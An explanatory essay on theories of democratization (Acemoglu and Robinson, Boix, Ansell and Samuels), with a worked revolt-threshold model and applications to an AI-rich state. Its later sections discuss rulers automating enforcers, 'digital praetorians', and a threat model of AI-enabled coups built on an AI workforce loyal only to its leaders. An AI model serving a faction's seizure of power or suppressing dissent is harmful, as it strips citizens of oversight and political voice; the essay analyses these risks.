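Citizens can also win rights by threatening their rulers at home. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known theory of this process, beginning with *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They ask why an elite frightened by unrest would give the vote to people who will probably tax it more heavily, when paying them off would cost it less than giving up power.

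Their answer resembles Ticchi and Vindigni's theory of soldiers and the vote, with a revolt in place of a foreign war. The elite again has a commitment problem. People do not believe its promise of money because it will have no reason to keep paying later, so it has to grant the vote instead. Mass unrest is hard to organize and seldom lasts. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that it tends to come with a depression, a failed harvest or a war. Once it ends, citizens may not be able to threaten the elite again for years.

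### When revolt pays

Acemoglu (2026), in the lecture notes *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, gives a simple version of the model. A rich elite receives a share θ of all income, and everyone else, "the poor", lives on the remaining 1 − θ. A revolution always succeeds and gives the poor everything, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy, so they end up with 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays when

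θ > μ

In most years the poor cannot organize, which the model represents by setting μ to 1. In occasional "threat years", μ is lower.

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that mean income is 1, that 90% of people are poor, that θ is 0.6, and that μ is 0.5 in threat years. A poor person earns 0.444 a year under the elite and would get 0.556 after a revolution, so revolt pays. Now suppose that the elite tries to prevent a revolution by equalizing all incomes in threat years only, so that everyone gets 1 in those years. Whether this is enough depends on q, the probability that any later year is also a threat year. With a discount factor of 0.9, each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, and the current year makes up a tenth of the value of all years from now on. The average income that a poor person can expect, weighted in this way, is

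0.444 + (0.1 + 0.9q) × 0.556

This exceeds 0.556 only if q is above about 0.11. Temporary transfers can therefore prevent a revolution if threats recur more often than about once in nine years. If threats are rarer, the elite has to grant the vote or use repression.

| Elite's share of income (θ) | Share destroyed by revolution (μ) | Does revolt pay? | Transfers are enough if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
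| 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | No | No transfers needed |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.17 |

A well-organized working class may be less likely to win the vote, because the elite expects to face it again soon and so has a reason to keep redistributing income. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France, with weaker labor movements, extended the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute Germany's path to the danger of invasion, and we cannot tell from one country which explanation is right.

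The threshold of 0.11 assumes that people do not punish broken promises. If the elite instead expects that breaking its word will bring a revolution at the next opportunity, it can credibly promise some transfers in quiet years too. Under Acemoglu's equations for this case, the threshold in the first example falls to about 0.01, so the commitment problem becomes serious only when threats are very rare.

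The example also makes repression look too attractive. Equalizing all incomes every year would cut a rich person's income from 6 to 1, so the elite would rather repress each threat, even if that cost it all its income in those years. Under the theory, democracy emerges only if voters tax more moderately than this or repression is likely to fail. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that repression can end in revolution, the worst outcome for an elite, or bring sanctions, as it did for South Africa in the 1980s.

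### Inequality and wealth that can leave

In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), Carles Boix also argues that elites resist democracy because they expect voters to tax them. As von Knebel summarizes the theory, elites have less to fear when incomes are fairly equal, because the poor then have less to gain from redistribution, and when assets are mobile, because owners can then easily move their wealth out of the government's reach. Owners of oil wells, for example, can't do this.

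The two theories make different predictions about equal societies:

| Inequality | Acemoglu and Robinson | Boix |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Autocracy lasts, because revolt would gain people little | Democracy is most likely, because the rich have little to lose |
| Intermediate | Democracy is most likely | Democracy is less likely |
| High | The elite uses repression | The elite uses repression, unless its wealth is mobile |

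South Korea and Taiwan fit Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction better. Around 1950, facing a communist threat, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Both were then relatively equal, but neither became a democracy until decades later. However, two countries with hostile communist neighbors are a weak test of a general theory. The disagreement may not matter much for an AI-rich state, where the main worry is extreme inequality, which favors repression under both theories.

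### What riots and strikes achieved

When Earl Grey, the British prime minister, introduced the bill that became the Reform Act of 1832, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He was trying to win over a Parliament of landowners, so he had reason to stress the danger. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck provide better evidence in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). They studied the Swing riots, in which English farm laborers burned barns and smashed threshing machines. Many of these riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, so Aidt and Franck could compare the number within 10 kilometers of each constituency with the election results. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform.

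The laborers did not get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson report that the act raised the electorate to 813,000, mainly by enfranchising the middle classes, and left some 23 million people without a vote. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million in 1867, after a recession and riots in London's Hyde Park, and doubled in 1884. People whose unrest leads to a reform may therefore wait decades to get the vote themselves.

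British elites may also have had something to gain from reform, even without a threat of revolution. In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?* (2004), Lizzeri and Persico argue that a politician with few voters can win by handing out favors, which leaves members of the elite who do not receive them worse off. Favors become less effective when more people can vote. This explanation and the one about riots could both be right, since fear could have persuaded some members of Parliament and self-interest others.

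Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory across Europe. According to Acemoglu, they estimated how a measure of revolutionary threat affected the share of adults who could vote, allowing for the previous share and for differences between countries and years. Reform can calm or provoke unrest, so they used political change in neighboring countries to isolate the effect of the threat. But news from abroad can spread democratic ideas as well as fear of revolution. Acemoglu concludes that some evidence supports the theory but that "much remains to be done".

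The theory fits recent decades less well. In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined each democratic transition between 1980 and 2000 and found that conflict between elites and the masses over distribution played an important part in just over half. Many of these transitions took place in very unequal countries, where Boix, like Acemoglu and Robinson, would expect repression.

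To explain why unequal countries democratize, Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that newly rich groups without political power, such as industrialists under a landed aristocracy, fear the state more than they fear poor voters. These groups press for representation to protect their property from the state, so inequality can help democracy when it grows because such a group is getting rich. Acemoglu's work with Robinson and others supports their doubt about redistribution. He reports that democracies collect more tax than autocracies but seem to reduce inequality little, if at all.

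Ordinary people can take little comfort about AI from Ansell and Samuels's theory. The owners of AI companies might well want protection from a government that could seize their wealth. But they would be few, and they could seek guarantees for themselves without demanding votes for anyone else.

The study closest to labor bargaining power is *Who Revolts?* (2019), by Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig. They recorded which social groups took part in anti-government movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers had the clearest link with later democratization. These workers also had unions and lived close together in cities, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from their ability to stop production. Boix, in *AI and democracy*, argues that industrialization helped bring about mass politics by changing where people lived as well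 as how they worked. People would still live in cities even if automation ended their ability to stop production.

### Leverage without jobs

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the poor have leverage because they can cause disorder, which they can do without jobs. The Swing rioters, for example, already had weak bargaining power as workers because threshing machines had taken away their winter work. They smashed the machines partly for that reason, and the riots still helped to change an election. Mass job losses could strengthen the motive for revolt by raising the elite's share of income.

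However, a strike works only if someone needs the strikers' labor. The people who build and power data centers could still do great damage by striking in an AI-rich state, but they would probably bargain for themselves. Displaced workers might also find it hard to organize in other ways. According to an essay in The New Republic, AI eliminates jobs before the workers in them can develop the shared identity that unions need. The Swing rioters had no national union either, but unlike software developers who work from home, they lived in villages where everyone knew who had lost work.

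Automation could also change what rebels would win. They can seize a farm and keep farming it, but they might not be able to use an AI system that its owners had locked or a foreign supplier had switched off. Acemoglu and Robinson note that some assets are harder to seize than others and may go to waste in a revolution. AI could raise both θ and μ in the example, so revolt could become more or less attractive.

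The effect on repression is easier to predict. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that industrialists have been less willing than landowners to use force, because their businesses rely on cooperation in the workplace and in trade. The owners of a largely automated economy would rely on it much less. Job losses would not stop people from rioting, but suppressing the riots would do less damage to the owners' businesses, even if police technology stayed the same.

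### Replacing the enforcers

Police technology will change, but better surveillance is not enough to suppress a revolt. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that rulers still need people to enforce their orders, and these people can shirk, defect or disobey. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky writes that rulers could address this problem by using AI to monitor their subordinates or to replace them. The essay summarizes an article Gunitsky wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier.

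Monitoring officials has had mixed results so far. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, however, Nagawa (2026) expects autocrats to use AI to root out officials who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate, unless democracies build new legal protections.

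*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that a system that monitors the public to predict who is dangerous needs a cutoff. If the cutoff is low, the police punish many harmless people and cause a backlash, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. More accurate predictions would reduce both kinds of error, so this obstacle to repression could weaken as AI improves.

Some governments already plan to replace officials with AI. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that this would make a ruler secure, because AI systems need engineers, whose work the ruler cannot judge. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to decide who would be emperor. During a coup, for example, these engineers could delay a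 warning by a few hours.

Many rulers would also depend on foreign companies. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data center in Abu Dhabi under American law. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Gunitsky and Schneier give good reasons to think that autocrats will remain vulnerable, but not that citizens will gain from it. A few well-paid engineers have less reason than ordinary soldiers to side with protesters, and could just as easily help a rival dictator. Some rulers have already looked for enforcers without local ties. In 2011, according to Gunitsky, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down revolts. The argument also depends on AI systems continuing to need human engineers.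 Gunitsky spoke with at least one prominent researcher who doubts that they will.

AI could help a government's opponents too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that activists can use it to organize and to expose corruption. Von Knebel cites a forecast that autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. Such weapons might keep rulers afraid, but they would not necessarily help the majority, since a small armed group could use them without public support.

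### Whether AI wealth could leave

If repression becomes easy, what elites would lose by tolerating democracy matters more. On Boix's theory, that loss depends partly on whether they can move their wealth abroad. Von Knebel expects AI wealth to be about as immobile as oil, and therefore doubts that growth from AI would do much to promote democracy.

This is only partly right, because companies can move models and profits abroad, though not data centers. A copied model earns nothing without chips to run it, so a company could not move its whole business at once. Over several years, though, it could build its new data centers in countries with lower taxes. Governments can also restrict where models go, as the US order of June 2026 did. AI wealth is probably easier to move than an oil field, but how much easier will depend on government policy and on how much computing capacity other countries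 have.

High capital mobility would give elites less reason to oppose democracy, but only because voters could not tax them much. In Acemoglu and Robinson's first model, the more income people can hide from taxation, the less the poor gain from the vote and the harder it is to prevent a revolution by granting it. People who had lost their wages and depended on public money could still have the vote, but their government could be unable to raise enough to support them.

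### Coups against democracy

In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson explain coups by a commitment problem on the other side. A recession or other crisis may give the elite a chance to seize power with the army's help. Voters could offer to lower taxes, but the elite knows that they can raise them again once the danger has passed. What happens depends on how much a coup would cost the elite, compared with the taxes it would avoid:

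- If a coup would be very costly, democracy is secure and voters set the taxes they want.
- If the cost is moderate, voters can prevent a coup by keeping taxes low in dangerous years.
- If a coup would be cheap, no tax cut is enough, and the country alternates between democracy and dictatorship.

Argentina is their main example of a country that alternated between democracy and dictatorship. Universal male suffrage took effect there in 1912, and coups overthrew democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976. In the model, higher inequality makes coups more likely because the rich pay more tax under democracy. However, Haggard and Kaufman found that conflict between elites and the masses drove fewer than a third of the democratic breakdowns between 1980 and 2000, so the theory probably explains only a minority of recent cases.

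For an AI-rich state, the case of moderate cost deserves as much attention as an actual coup. Citizens could still vote, but they would lose some of their voice because they would be afraid to vote for taxing the rich.

Automation could make coups easier by replacing people who might refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, but a general strike and civil servants' refusal to take orders defeated them within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to AI abilities useful for a coup. A strike like the one in 1920 would do little against people with a loyal AI workforce.

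Democracy also has defenders. Acemoglu and Robinson mention unions and the parties with a stake in elections, and add that voters may gain more control over the army. Of these, automation would weaken unions most directly, while parties could survive as long as people voted.

Elites may not need a coup if they can buy enough influence. In a later model that Acemoglu presents in the lectures, members of the elite spend money on lobbying and other forms of informal power. When a country becomes democratic, they spend more to offset the votes against them, and in the basic version they get their way just as often as before. They succeed more often when they are few and have more to gain, which might be true of the owners of AI. If democracy limits the effect of this spending, citizens win more often. In an AI-rich state, limits on political spending and lobbying could matter as much to citizens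 as protection against coups.
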